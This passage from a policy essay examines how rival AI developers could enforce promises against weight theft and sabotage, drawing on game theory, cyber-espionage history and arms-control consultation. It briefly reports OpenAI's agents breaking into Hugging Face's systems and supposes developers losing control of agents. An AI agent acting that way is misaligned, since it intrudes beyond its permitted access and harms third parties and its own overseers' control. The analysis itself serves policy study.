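If a player then makes a second error by mistaking a breach for compliance, it doesn't retaliate and both players return to cooperation. If it instead mistakes compliance for a breach, both players break their promises in every round and get 1 each. When the two errors are equally likely, the players spend half of their time alternating breaches, a quarter cooperating and a quarter in mutual breach. Their long-run average is ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 3 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25, the same as if each had tossed a coin in every round to decide whether to comply. Making errors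 rarer doesn't raise this average, because bad periods start less often but last longer.

The outcome could be worse for AI developers. A penalty such as cutting off access is open, so its target is unlikely to mistake it for compliance. The only errors left are false alarms, in which a developer mistakes compliance for a violation. The first false alarm would start alternating retaliation, and the second would turn it into mutual punishment, which no later false alarm would end.

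If each side has a 2% chance of a false alarm per quarter, the first false alarm will occur after about six years on average. An agreement that has to last only a few years might end before one occurs, unless the parties respond to each other much more often than once a quarter.

### Forgiveness and contrition

Generous tit for tat is a variant in which a player sometimes overlooks a breach. With Axelrod's payoffs, the player can forgive up to one breach in three without making cheating worthwhile. Suppose B forgives with probability *r*. If A cheats once, it gains 2 points in that round, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, B retaliates with probability 1 − *r*, and A then gets 0 instead of 3. A's expected loss is therefore 3(1 − *r*), which is at least as large as its gain of 2 if *r* is at most one-third.

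If both players forgive at this rate, a false alarm leads to two acts of retaliation on average before one side forgives. The forgiveness has to be random, because if B overlooked every third breach, A could save its cheating for those rounds.

A rival can also exploit a player that forgives too often. If B forgave half of all breaches, A could cheat in every round and get 5 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 3, the same as from cooperating. The safe rate of forgiveness is lower when a breach gains more than the 2 extra points A gets here. If stolen weights were worth far more than that, even occasional forgiveness could make stealing attractive.

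Poor detection has much the same effect as forgiveness. If B detects 90% of breaches, it can forgive only about one in four of those it detects before A gains by cheating. If B detects half, A expects to lose only 1.5 points after gaining 2, so A gains by cheating even if B never forgives. Developers with poor detection would need longer punishments before they could forgive any breaches.

In another variant, contrite tit for tat, the player that started the cycle ends it. If A breaks its promise by mistake, it accepts B's retaliation without retaliating in turn, and cooperation resumes after one round. This would suit an accident with AI agents only if the developer knew about it, and OpenAI took a week to find out that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

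Contrition doesn't fix a false alarm, because neither side thinks it is at fault. A knows that it kept its promise, and B believes that its retaliation was justified, so they take turns retaliating, as in the table. They can stop only if B learns that its alarm was false and then accepts A's retaliation as deserved. B could also exploit contrition by attacking A and claiming to be retaliating for something A's agents had done. If A were unsure what its agents had been doing, it might accept the attack without responding.

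### Waiting for more evidence

A party could also wait to retaliate until several alarms indicate a violation. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which the players agree to choose among their actions with certain probabilities. Players see each other's actions but not the probabilities behind them, so a single action seldom proves that someone broke the agreement. Each player therefore tests whether the others' past actions fit the agreement, and starts a permanent punishment only when the evidence against one of them is strong enough.

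A simplified example shows how the first of the two tests works. Suppose that B would set off A's alarm in 2% of quarters if it complied and in 50% if it copied A's model. A keeps a score that starts at 1. After each quarter, A takes the probability of that quarter's result if B is copying, divides it by the probability of the same result if B is complying, and multiplies the score by the answer. An alarm therefore multiplies the score by 0.5/0.02 = 25, and a quarter without an alarm multiplies it by 0.5/0.98, or about 0.51.

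If B complies, the expected score never rises above 1, so by Ville's inequality the chance that the score ever reaches 40 is at most one in 40. If A and B each punish only when the other's score reaches 40, the chance that either ever punishes the other wrongly is at most 5%, no matter how long the agreement lasts. Capitaine and colleagues estimate each player's behaviour from its record, so A would not need to know in advance how B might cheat.

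This test is weak because good behaviour builds up credit. If B copies from the start, A needs two alarms to reach 40, which takes about a year. If B starts after ten quiet quarters, the score is about 0.001 and A needs at least four alarms, which takes more than two years. A patient cheat could therefore comply until it had enough credit and then start copying. The guarantee that A will catch a cheat in a limited time covers only a player that cheats at the same rate throughout.

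The second test divides time into blocks and judges each one separately, so good behaviour in earlier blocks doesn't count. For example, A might review B every two years and punish it if at least two of the eight quarters had raised an alarm. That would catch 96% of rivals that copied throughout the block, and punish an innocent one about 1% of the time. This kind of test still works against cheats that change their behaviour over time. But every block carries a small risk of error, and Capitaine and colleagues prove that their version will eventually punish someone wrongly. On average this happens so late that it hardly affects the value of cooperation, though they acknowledge that it may seem unfair.

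| | Running score | Separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongful punishment** | Has a fixed limit for all time | Rare in each block, but certain eventually |
| **A rival that changes its behaviour** | May escape for a long time by building up credit | Gains little beyond the block in which it cheats |

Both tests suit copying through a public service, which goes on for months and leaves a long record. They are almost useless for a single theft of weights, because there may never be a second alarm. To be surer about one event, a victim has to investigate it, and two American cases show how differently such investigations can turn out.

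### Solar Sunrise

Iraq was wrongly suspected of the Pentagon break-ins of February 1998, which American investigators named Solar Sunrise. The hackers were teenagers in California and Israel. They got into at least 11 military systems through a known flaw in the Solaris operating system. None of the systems was classified, but according to the National Security Archive (2023), they included the logistics and accounting systems that the military needed to deploy its forces.

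Two things pointed to Iraq. The United States was sending about 2,000 Marines to the Gulf because of its dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators also found that the attackers had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security* reported that Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Clinton early in the search that the break-ins might be the first shots of a cyber war, perhaps by Iraq.

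Hamre said in March that officials had become convinced after about a week that the attackers were "probably hackers", but the overseas connection left them unsure (quoted in Kozaryn, 1998, *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*). Baliga and colleagues write that the Defense Department blamed Iraq, which makes officials sound more certain than they do in Hamre's account.

Investigators obtained the proof by following the attackers instead of shutting them out. They kept the attackers away from new systems, steered them to ones the attackers had already entered, and fed them worthless files. At the same time, investigators sought nine court orders to trace the connections from one internet provider to the next. The connections led to Cloverdale, California. According to an FBI note published by the National Security Archive, agents searched two homes on 25 February, and both Californian suspects confessed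 in front of their parents.

Investigators needed court orders, which slowed the search but also required them to assemble evidence at each step. The damage was limited enough for them to wait, and no rule obliged the United States to retaliate by a certain date. A one-week deadline for responding would have passed while Iraq was still a suspect.

Luck helped too. On 23 February, two days before the searches, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan reached an inspections deal with Iraq that averted American air strikes. If the strikes had gone ahead, Iraq would have had a much stronger motive for a cyberattack, and American officials might have been more willing to believe it had launched one.

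### Yellow rain

In September 1981 US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies for use in Laos and Cambodia. Refugees had said that aircraft dropped a yellow substance, which became known as yellow rain, and that people who touched it fell ill or died. A laboratory had also found the poisons on a leaf and twig from Cambodia. The United States later put the number of deaths, including some in Afghanistan, at more than 10,000. Using the poisons would have violated a 1925 ban on chemical and biological warfare, and supplying them would have violated the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

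Later investigations weakened the evidence. The yellow spots were mostly pollen. Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, and several colleagues argued that they were the droppings of wild honeybees, which leave their nests in swarms and defecate in flight. Government laboratories in the United States and Britain failed to confirm the poisons in the samples they tested. An American team that began re-interviewing refugees in 1983 found much of the earlier testimony unreliable.

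The accusers had not established the false-alarm rate, which was how often leaves in Southeast Asia carried yellow spots when nobody had attacked. They had collected few samples for comparison. Chinese scientists had already traced a similar yellow shower to bees in the 1970s.

The United States responded, but in limited ways. It publicly accused the Soviet Union and asked the United Nations to investigate, but the UN experts could not get into Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. The Reagan administration also cited the accusation in arguing for new chemical weapons, and production resumed in 1987 after an 18-year break. The United States stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention. It could have complained formally to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

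The United States has never retracted the accusation, and a few researchers still think some attacks took place. In Solar Sunrise, the evidence was on American networks and the culprits confessed, whereas the evidence about yellow rain was in countries the United States could not enter. By the time the bee explanation appeared, the American government had publicly committed itself to the accusation. An accusation about a secret training run in a rival's data centre would be much more like yellow rain than Solar Sunrise.

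### Whether cyber incidents escalate

The record of cyber conflict between states is fairly reassuring. The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had cyber disputes between 2001 and 2011, and that most of the disputes were minor. In survey experiments by Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, Americans were less willing to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack that did the same damage.

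States have also kept their retaliation within cyberspace. In April 2020 hackers tried to disrupt Israeli water facilities, and in May a cyberattack snarled traffic at an Iranian port. Officials attributed the first attack to Iran and the second to Israel. More attacks followed on both sides, much like the alternation in tit for tat, but this exchange did not itself start a war. The clearest case of a military response came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The two sides were already exchanging rockets and air strikes.

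This evidence has two weaknesses as a guide to AI agreements. Researchers can count only the incidents that become public, and few of those threatened anything as valuable as a lead in AI. More importantly, states have avoided escalation partly because they were free to doubt the evidence, wait or settle for a protest. Detection-triggered reciprocity removes some of that freedom to make the threat of a response believable. The restraint that makes cyber conflict look safe is also a reason to doubt that victims will respond to a breach.

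### Automatic retaliation

Software that responds without waiting for anyone's approval could make the threat of retaliation more believable, but it would also remove the person who might notice a mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles, a consideration the system did not take into account. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

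Two automatic systems can also react to each other. In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that each set the price of a biology textbook in proportion to the other seller's price, which drove it above $23 million. If two developers' systems retaliated against each other every minute, they could go through more rounds in an hour than quarterly responses would produce in a decade. A third party could also start such an exchange deliberately with a false flag operation.

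Speed matters far more for protection than for punishment, because a week's delay hardly weakens a penalty. A developer can therefore let software block a suspicious account or cut off a large outgoing transfer, then have people investigate before it penalizes anyone. If the alarm was false, the developer can restore access within hours.

This approach is less useful against theft of weights, because blocking the connection achieves nothing once the files have been taken. If the investigation took three weeks, as it did in Solar Sunrise, it could outlast the response window. The victim would then have to choose between punishing a suspect it is unsure of and responding after the thief has begun to benefit.

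## What agreements on cyber conduct have achieved

Governments have already made agreements about hacking that no court could enforce. In September 2015 the United States and China agreed not to steal each other's trade secrets by hacking for commercial gain. This is the closest precedent for an agreement not to steal model weights. American officials threatened a penalty before China agreed, watched for breaches afterwards, and later accused China of breaking the agreement.

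### The charges of 2014 and the threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published evidence that Unit 61398 of the Chinese army had been stealing from companies for years. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers with hacking five companies and a steelworkers' union. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* calls these the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. Prosecutors said that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse while it was building four nuclear power plants in China. Another allegedly took data on production costs and lawyers' emails from the solar company SolarWorld during a trade dispute. Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reported that China summoned the American ambassador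 and suspended cooperation on cyber issues.

The charges had little effect on the officers as long as they stayed in China, but sanctions could do more damage. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the government freeze the property of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks or cyber theft. By late August newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing to use it against China. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

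President Xi Jinping was due in Washington that month. Segal and Laskai write in *A New Old Threat* that sanctions on state-owned companies and senior officials would have overshadowed the visit, so Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate. The threat of sanctions probably led to China's promise. Until then, China had rejected the American distinction between commercial and other spying as hypocritical, but it accepted the distinction within weeks of the first reports about sanctions.

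### What the two governments promised

Under the understanding of 25 September, neither government "will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" with the intent of giving companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The text appears in White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015). Almost every phrase narrows the promise:

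- "Cyber-enabled" leaves out an employee who walks out with the documents.
- "Knowingly" leaves out private hackers whose work the government can say it knew nothing about. According to a White House transcript, Xi told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people, and Obama said he understood.
- The words about intent leave out ordinary espionage. Earlier that year, the American government had discovered that hackers had stolen the personal records of about 22 million people from its personnel office. Officials suspected China, but the promise would have allowed the theft.

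Segal and Laskai add that the promise might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, because the thief could claim a national security motive.

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for information about malicious activity, to hold ministerial talks twice a year and to set up a hotline. They did not agree on inspections or penalties. Obama said sanctions remained available and that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" China later made similar promises to Britain, Australia and Canada, and joined the other G20 governments in making a general one.

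### FireEye's count of intrusions

The best public evidence on whether China kept its word came nine months later from FireEye, the security company that had bought Mandiant. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 hacking groups that the company believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. It found 262 network compromises by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries. FireEye defined a compromise as a successful remote entry into a victim's network.

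FireEye plotted the number of active compromises each month. The table combines FireEye's account with figures from Segal and Laskai and from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

| Date | Event | Active compromises |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2013** | Mandiant exposes Unit 61398 | About 60 |
| **April 2014** | Last full month before the charges | More than 70 |
| **Mid-2014** | Charges announced in May | Decline begins |
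| **Summer 2015** | Reports of sanctions; Xi prepares to visit | A further drop |
| **May 2016** | Eight months after the promise | Fewer than 5 |

The fall was over 90%, but most of these intrusions would not have broken the promise even if they had come after it. FireEye counted intrusions whether or not the hackers stole anything, and included spying on governments and intrusions by groups that may not have worked for the Chinese state. It identified the groups from clues such as their tools, targets, working hours and language settings, and doubted that the government directed all of them to the same degree.

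The monthly figures also seem to count every intrusion under way that month, because February 2013 and April 2014 alone would otherwise account for half of the 262. If so, an intrusion that lasted a year would appear 12 times. Some intrusions were also still undiscovered. The blog emptywheel pointed out that the numbers might rise as companies called FireEye in about hacks that had started months or years earlier. By Mandiant's own figures, the median time to discovery in 2015 was 146 days, so many break-ins from early 2016 would have been missing from a report published that June. The delay makes the last few points on the chart unreliable, but it cannot explain a decline that began two years earlier.

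FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the fall in Chinese hacking, since it earned money by cleaning up after hackers. That summer it cut jobs and lowered its revenue forecast for the year from at least $780 million to at most $728 million. International Business Times' *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* quotes the company as saying its clean-up projects had become smaller and shorter.

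### Signs that the theft continued

Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to China had tried to break into an American company the day after the promise. It saw attempts on seven technology and drug companies in about three weeks, and said its software had blocked them. FireEye described ten cases of hackers breaking into companies after the promise. In several, the hackers had viewed or packaged files, but FireEye did not report seeing any business files leave a network. Such cases look like preparation for theft, which a promise that bans only theft does not clearly cover.

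A better candidate for a breach came in January 2016, when hackers took files about a new satellite-navigation product from Trimble, an American company. In November 2017 prosecutors announced charges against three people connected with Boyusec, a Chinese security company, but did not accuse the Chinese government. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* (2018) notes that, according to the indictment, the product had no military applications. It adds that Boyusec seems to have been a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. It still found only limited evidence of intrusions since 2015 that blatantly broke the promise as worded.

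Five months later, a review by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and partners in the United States and Germany was much more critical. It found China clearly or probably in breach of its promises to all three countries, according to The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018). The two assessments differ partly because the earlier one focused on whether particular intrusions broke the exact terms, which is hard to prove when nobody can see how the thief uses the files.

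### The accusations of 2018

In March 2018 President Trump stated in a memorandum that China conducted and supported theft from American companies' networks, and he ordered action on tariffs (Federal Register, 2018). In July the State Department was still "closely monitoring" whether China kept its commitments, according to Inside Cybersecurity. In November Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. Bloomberg reported that he thought China's behaviour had worsened over the past year, but he also acknowledged that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015, according to the South China Morning Post.

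On 20 December prosecutors charged two members of the group APT10, which they said worked with the Ministry of State Security. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged* describes how the group broke into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, stole administrators' passwords and used them to reach the clients' networks. The campaign began by 2014 and continued after China's promise, with victims in at least 12 countries, including a biotechnology company, a mining company and a maker of car parts. Rosenstein said this violated China's commitment (*Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*). Several allies made their own accusations at the same time, including the Australian Government in *Attribution of Chinese cyber-enabled commercial intellectual property theft* (2018).

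The administration had also planned sanctions on Chinese organizations that benefited from the hacks, but it held off for fear of upsetting trade talks, according to *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a press report reposted by Miller Politics. American tariffs were already hurting China, but hacking was only one of the grievances behind them. In 2015 China could avoid a penalty by making one promise, but by 2018 it would have faced most of the tariffs even if it had stopped all commercial hacking.

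### Why the intrusions fell

If the threat of sanctions caused the decline, the decline should have started around April 2015, when Obama signed his order, and mainly affected commercial theft from American companies. In FireEye's data it began in mid-2014, so the threat was not the original cause. The threat could still have kept numbers down or caused the further drop before Xi's visit. FireEye suspected that somebody in China had arranged that drop to avoid bad publicity. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, counted the threat among several causes that "all contributed to a positive result", NDTV reported.

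The charges of May 2014 fit the start of the decline much better. So does a second explanation, that Xi was reorganizing the army and cracking down on corruption. According to Segal's contribution to the Australian review, many army hackers had been using official equipment after work to steal for private gain. The anti-corruption campaign made that dangerous, and the army then told its hackers to concentrate on military work. If this explanation is right, the decline should have been largest among army groups, whatever country they were attacking, and it could have happened without any promise.

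The evidence on other countries is mixed. FireEye found a decline across the United States and the 25 other countries combined, while Segal and Laskai report that Chinese attacks in South-East Asia increased as those on American networks fell. One of the groups FireEye studied stopped attacking organisations in the United States after 2014 but kept breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. This suggests that at least some hackers changed targets for diplomatic reasons.

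A third possibility is that the hackers became harder to detect. If so, investigators should later have found more sophisticated thefts dating from the quiet period, and they did find some, including APT10's. Segal and Laskai suggest that Beijing may always have planned to move commercial espionage from the army's easily detected hackers to more careful ones at the Ministry of State Security. MERICS's *Here to stay* likewise describes a shift from mass phishing emails to long, targeted attacks.

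Stealthier attacks and a real decline could also both have contributed. If the number of intrusions fell by two-thirds and the share that victims detected fell from 50% to 15%, detected intrusions would fall by 90%, as FireEye's count did. Joyce's remark makes it unlikely that stealth explains the whole drop, because the National Security Agency has its own sources inside foreign networks and also saw a dramatic fall. But the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm when one break-in at a service provider can give access to dozens of clients' networks. Segal, in *Is China Still Stealing Western Intellectual Property?*, argues that the right measure is the effect on American economic interests.

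| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat of sanctions** | China negotiated once sanctions looked likely; a further drop before the visit | The decline began nearly a year before the order |
| **Charges of 2014** | The decline began within weeks | Xi's reforms were under way at the same time |
| **Army reorganisation** | Commercial theft moved from the army to another agency | Attacks on some other countries rose |
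| **Stealthier methods** | Later discoveries from the quiet period | The National Security Agency also saw a large fall |

To separate these causes, researchers would need counts of intrusions by sponsor, country and purpose, dated by when each one started, which FireEye did not publish. Most likely, the reorganisation and the charges started the decline, and American pressure then gave China a reason to publicly promise a change that was already partly under way. The case is therefore strong evidence that a threat can extract a promise, but much weaker evidence that it can enforce one. AI developers could learn more from their own agreement if they decided at the start how to record incidents.

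### The UN norms of 2015

In July 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to follow them. In 2021 a working group open to every UN member reaffirmed the norms by consensus, and another expert group added guidance on how to apply each one. In July 2025 governments agreed to replace these temporary groups with a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which holds regular meetings and a review conference every five years. It also works by consensus, so a state accused of a breach can block any finding against it.

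None of the norms bans espionage or the theft of trade secrets. Those closest to a promise between AI developers deal with sabotage and its aftermath:

| Norm | Use for AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical infrastructure:** states should not intentionally damage systems that provide essential public services, contrary to international law | Attacks on data centres | Each state decides what is critical, and a training run may serve no public yet |
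| **Supply chains:** states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of products and prevent harmful hidden functions | Poisoned data and backdoors | "Reasonable steps" is vague |
| **Attribution:** states should consider all relevant information, including the wider context, after an incident | Restraint before blaming a rival | It sets no standard of proof |

A government can bring AI facilities closer to protection under the first norm on its own, as Britain did in 2024 when it classed its data centres as critical national infrastructure. But the norms are not law, so breaking one does not in itself entitle the victim to take countermeasures.

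Russia's conduct is the clearest evidence that the norms do little to restrain a state in a serious conflict. In December 2015, five months after the experts agreed, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. American prosecutors charged officers of Russian military intelligence almost five years later, in the same case as the attack on the Winter Olympics. In June 2017 the same agency hid destructive software, NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It spread around the world and did what the White House estimated was about $10 billion of damage. Segal and Laskai list seven countries that jointly blamed Russia the following February, and the United States imposed sanctions in March. Russia endorsed the norms again in 2021. On the day it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems there and elsewhere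 in Europe.

Uren (2025), in *When Do Cyber Campaigns Cross a Line?*, doubts that the people who plan cyber operations care about norms. He was responding to a paper from Interface, a German think tank, which argues that more concrete definitions of irresponsible conduct would help guide states. Both could be right, because a clear definition can help the victim's allies agree on a response even if it does not deter the attacker. The seven governments that accused Russia over NotPetya had a shared standard to cite, but they took eight months to make the accusation, and their sanctions did not prevent later attacks.

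### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. The hackers used stolen passwords and tools already installed on the victims' computers, which left little malicious software to find. In February 2024 American agencies said the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war.

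The American response was mostly defensive. With a court's permission, the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of hijacked routers, and the agencies published advice on how to find the intruders. The hackers soon tried to rebuild their network. China publicly called Volt Typhoon an American invention. In April 2025, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an indirect admission.

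Volt Typhoon may not have broken the norm on critical infrastructure, because the norm covers damage rather than access, and no service is known to have failed as a result of the intrusions. But the owner of a power station cannot reasonably wait for damage before treating such access as hostile. A promise not to sabotage AI training would have the same gap unless it also banned unauthorized access to the other side's systems. Even with that ban, a five-year delay in detecting a breach would be longer than the useful life of any current AI model.

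The United States' own reported conduct also weakens its accusations. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American hackers had placed potentially crippling software in Russia's power grid. If both sides do this, each may see its own access as a deterrent and the other's as preparation for an attack, and neither has much reason to enforce the norm.

### What companies have promised

In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook, Cisco and Nokia, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which later grew to more than 150 members. The signatories pledged to protect users everywhere, protect their products from tampering, help users and developers defend themselves, and work together on security. They also said they "will not help governments launch cyberattacks against innocent citizens and enterprises".

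The Accord's text sets no penalty for a member that breaks these pledges. The signatories promised to report publicly on their progress, but they created no procedure for hearing complaints or expelling members. No member appears to have been penalized for a breach. A breach would also be hard to detect, because a company that helps an intelligence service will normally do so in secret and may be under a legal order to stay silent. The pledges mainly protect customers. If one signatory hacked another, the victim could not usefully respond by withdrawing cooperation under the Accord.

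The Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which France launched in November 2018, is closer in subject to the AI promises. The governments and companies that joined it supported preventing the theft of trade secrets for competitive advantage. But it too has no penalties, and China and Russia did not join.

Companies have enforced rules much more effectively in the market for website certificates, the digital documents that let a browser check that a site is genuine. A few companies issue them under shared rules, and browser makers can refuse to accept an issuer's certificates. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest issuers, had created certificates for Google's sites without permission, some of which appeared in public logs. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate. In 2017 Google's engineers accused Symantec of failing to supervise how at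 least 30,000 certificates were issued. Symantec said the problem involved only 127, but it sold its certificate business for about $950 million while Google and Mozilla were preparing to stop accepting its certificates. Google's Chrome browser finished phasing them out in October 2018.

Detection and response worked almost as intended in this case. The logs made breaches visible, each certificate carried its issuer's signature, and the issuer could not do business without the browsers. Google could also phase in the penalty to give innocent websites time to replace their certificates. AI developers have less power over each other than browser makers have over issuers. A cloud company or chip supplier would be better placed to enforce rules this way if the offender depended on it.

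### Where restraint held, and how AI differs

China and Symantec both made concessions when doing so could avoid or reduce a specific loss. Russia had no such incentive in 2022, because Western governments were about to penalize it for the invasion anyway. China's incentive had also begun to weaken by 2018. Segal and Laskai suggest that Chinese officials may have seen little to gain from honouring the agreement once Washington was restricting their companies and taxing their exports. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the Trimble theft happened in January 2016, when relations were still fairly good. Even so, governments have a reason to keep the penalty for theft separate from their other disputes, which the United States again failed to do in the 2026 distillation dispute.

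China also found the 2015 promise easy to accept because it could go on spying for military purposes. The same exemption would make a promise not to steal model weights useless. An advanced model can both write software for a business and find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, so an intelligence service that stole one could nearly always claim a security motive. A useful promise would have to ban the theft whatever its purpose. No major power has accepted such a limit on its spies, and governments may become less willing to accept one as the stakes in AI rise.

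The diplomacy was also slow. The promise came 31 months after Mandiant exposed Unit 61398, and the presidential memorandum that accused China of continued theft came 30 months after that. Prosecutors announced the charges in the Trimble case 22 months after the theft. These delays were tolerable for industrial secrets, because a company that steals the design of a power station still has to build it, but a thief can use stolen model weights far sooner.

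Finally, a large fall in theft is a success when each theft does limited harm, but it may not be enough when one theft can decide a race. Suppose a developer faces 60 serious attempts on its weights a year, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. If an agreement cuts the attempts by 90%, to six, that chance falls to 11%. But if the remaining six come from a more careful agency that succeeds 10% of the time, the chance is 47%. Both outcomes would look equally good by FireEye's measure.

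## Adding notification, fact-finding and inspection

When the United States and China made their 2015 promise on hacking, they did not agree on a procedure for examining disputed evidence, so later accusations were one government's word against the other's.

Detection and response can work without notification, fact-finding or inspection when the evidence is plain and the response is easy to reverse, as when a company blocks accounts that are copying its model. A suspected theft of weights is harder to handle because the victim may have only one ambiguous alarm and several suspects, and the penalty may hurt both sides. Hugging Face and OpenAI established who was behind the July attack only because OpenAI called, which it had no obligation to do. Rivals could agree beforehand on what to do between an alarm and a response.

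### Talking before retaliating

The least burdensome addition is a duty for each party to notify the others of serious incidents, including its own accidents, and to ask a suspect for an explanation before penalizing it. This mainly strengthens the fourth premise, that false alarms are rare enough not to destroy cooperation. The process takes time and gives a guilty party a chance to lie or destroy evidence.

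Whether consultation is worthwhile depends on how reliable the alarms are. Take the repeated game with a year-long punishment and an alarm that detects half of all breaches. Suppose that consultation clears up three in four false alarms but lets a guilty party explain away one in five real ones. These figures are invented, but the pattern they produce is informative.

| False alarms before consultation | Consultation | Largest gain deterred | Share of quarters spent punishing |
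|---|---|---|---|
| **2% of quarters** | No | 1.66 | 7% |
| **2% of quarters** | Yes | 1.44 | 2% |
| **20% of quarters** | No | 0.64 | 44% |
| **20% of quarters** | Yes | 1.10 | 17% |

Consultation reduces needless punishments. It slightly weakens deterrence when alarms are good but strengthens it when they are poor, because a threat deters more when good behaviour reliably avoids punishment.

### Two Cold War precedents

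In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences and freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. Each side checked the other with its own satellites, without inspectors. They created the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubts about compliance, and it met in private at least twice a year.

An early dispute arose after American intelligence noticed in 1973 that the Soviet Union was building silos of an unfamiliar design at its missile sites. If the silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the freeze. The Soviet side said they were protected launch-control posts, and the United States accepted this explanation as it gathered more intelligence.

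Consultation worked because the Americans could check the answer, but it worked much less well against a deliberate breach. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow a radar of that type. Soviet officials insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989. A radar stays in place during a dispute, but if an AI developer says a suspicious data transfer was a routine backup, its rival may have nothing to inspect.

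The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also of 1972, dealt with dangerous behaviour between the two navies, whose ships had been shadowing and aiming guns at each other, and sometimes colliding. The agreement banned simulated attacks and required ships to stay clear of each other and signal their intentions. It set no penalties, but it required the navies to exchange information about incidents through their attachés and meet every year to review them.

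In April 1984, when relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were very bad, the Soviet aircraft carrier Minsk fired signal flares at an American frigate, the Harold E. Holt, and hit it. The two navies handled the incident as a breach of the rules of seamanship, and it did not become a crisis between the governments. It helped that the people discussing it were naval officers who understood how such incidents happen.

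AI developers could copy this quite directly by having their security teams talk to each other. A team that discovered its own agents in a rival's network would tell the rival at once, stop the agents and hand over the logs. OpenAI did roughly this on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. The comparison is seriously weakened by the fact that a captain can see whose ship is firing, while a developer may not know whose agents are attacking it. Consultation does little to identify the attacker unless the developer responsible is willing to admit it.

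### The American proposal to China

The United States and China have now agreed to something similar for AI. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a Reuters report from early September 2026, Washington had suggested that American and Chinese AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Washington also wanted to discuss distillation.

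On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they did not discuss export controls on chips. Five days later, at the end of President Xi's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries would set up a channel for such incidents and hold further talks by November. China's State Council confirmed this the next day, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

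The details were still missing two months later. Bessent said in November that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of talks as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

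Even a working channel would help mainly with accidents. A government whose companies have lost control of some agents may well want to tell its rival before the rival assumes the worst, but a government that has ordered a theft will not report it. After a theft, the channel would mainly let the victim ask questions, which the published wording does not oblige the other side to answer.

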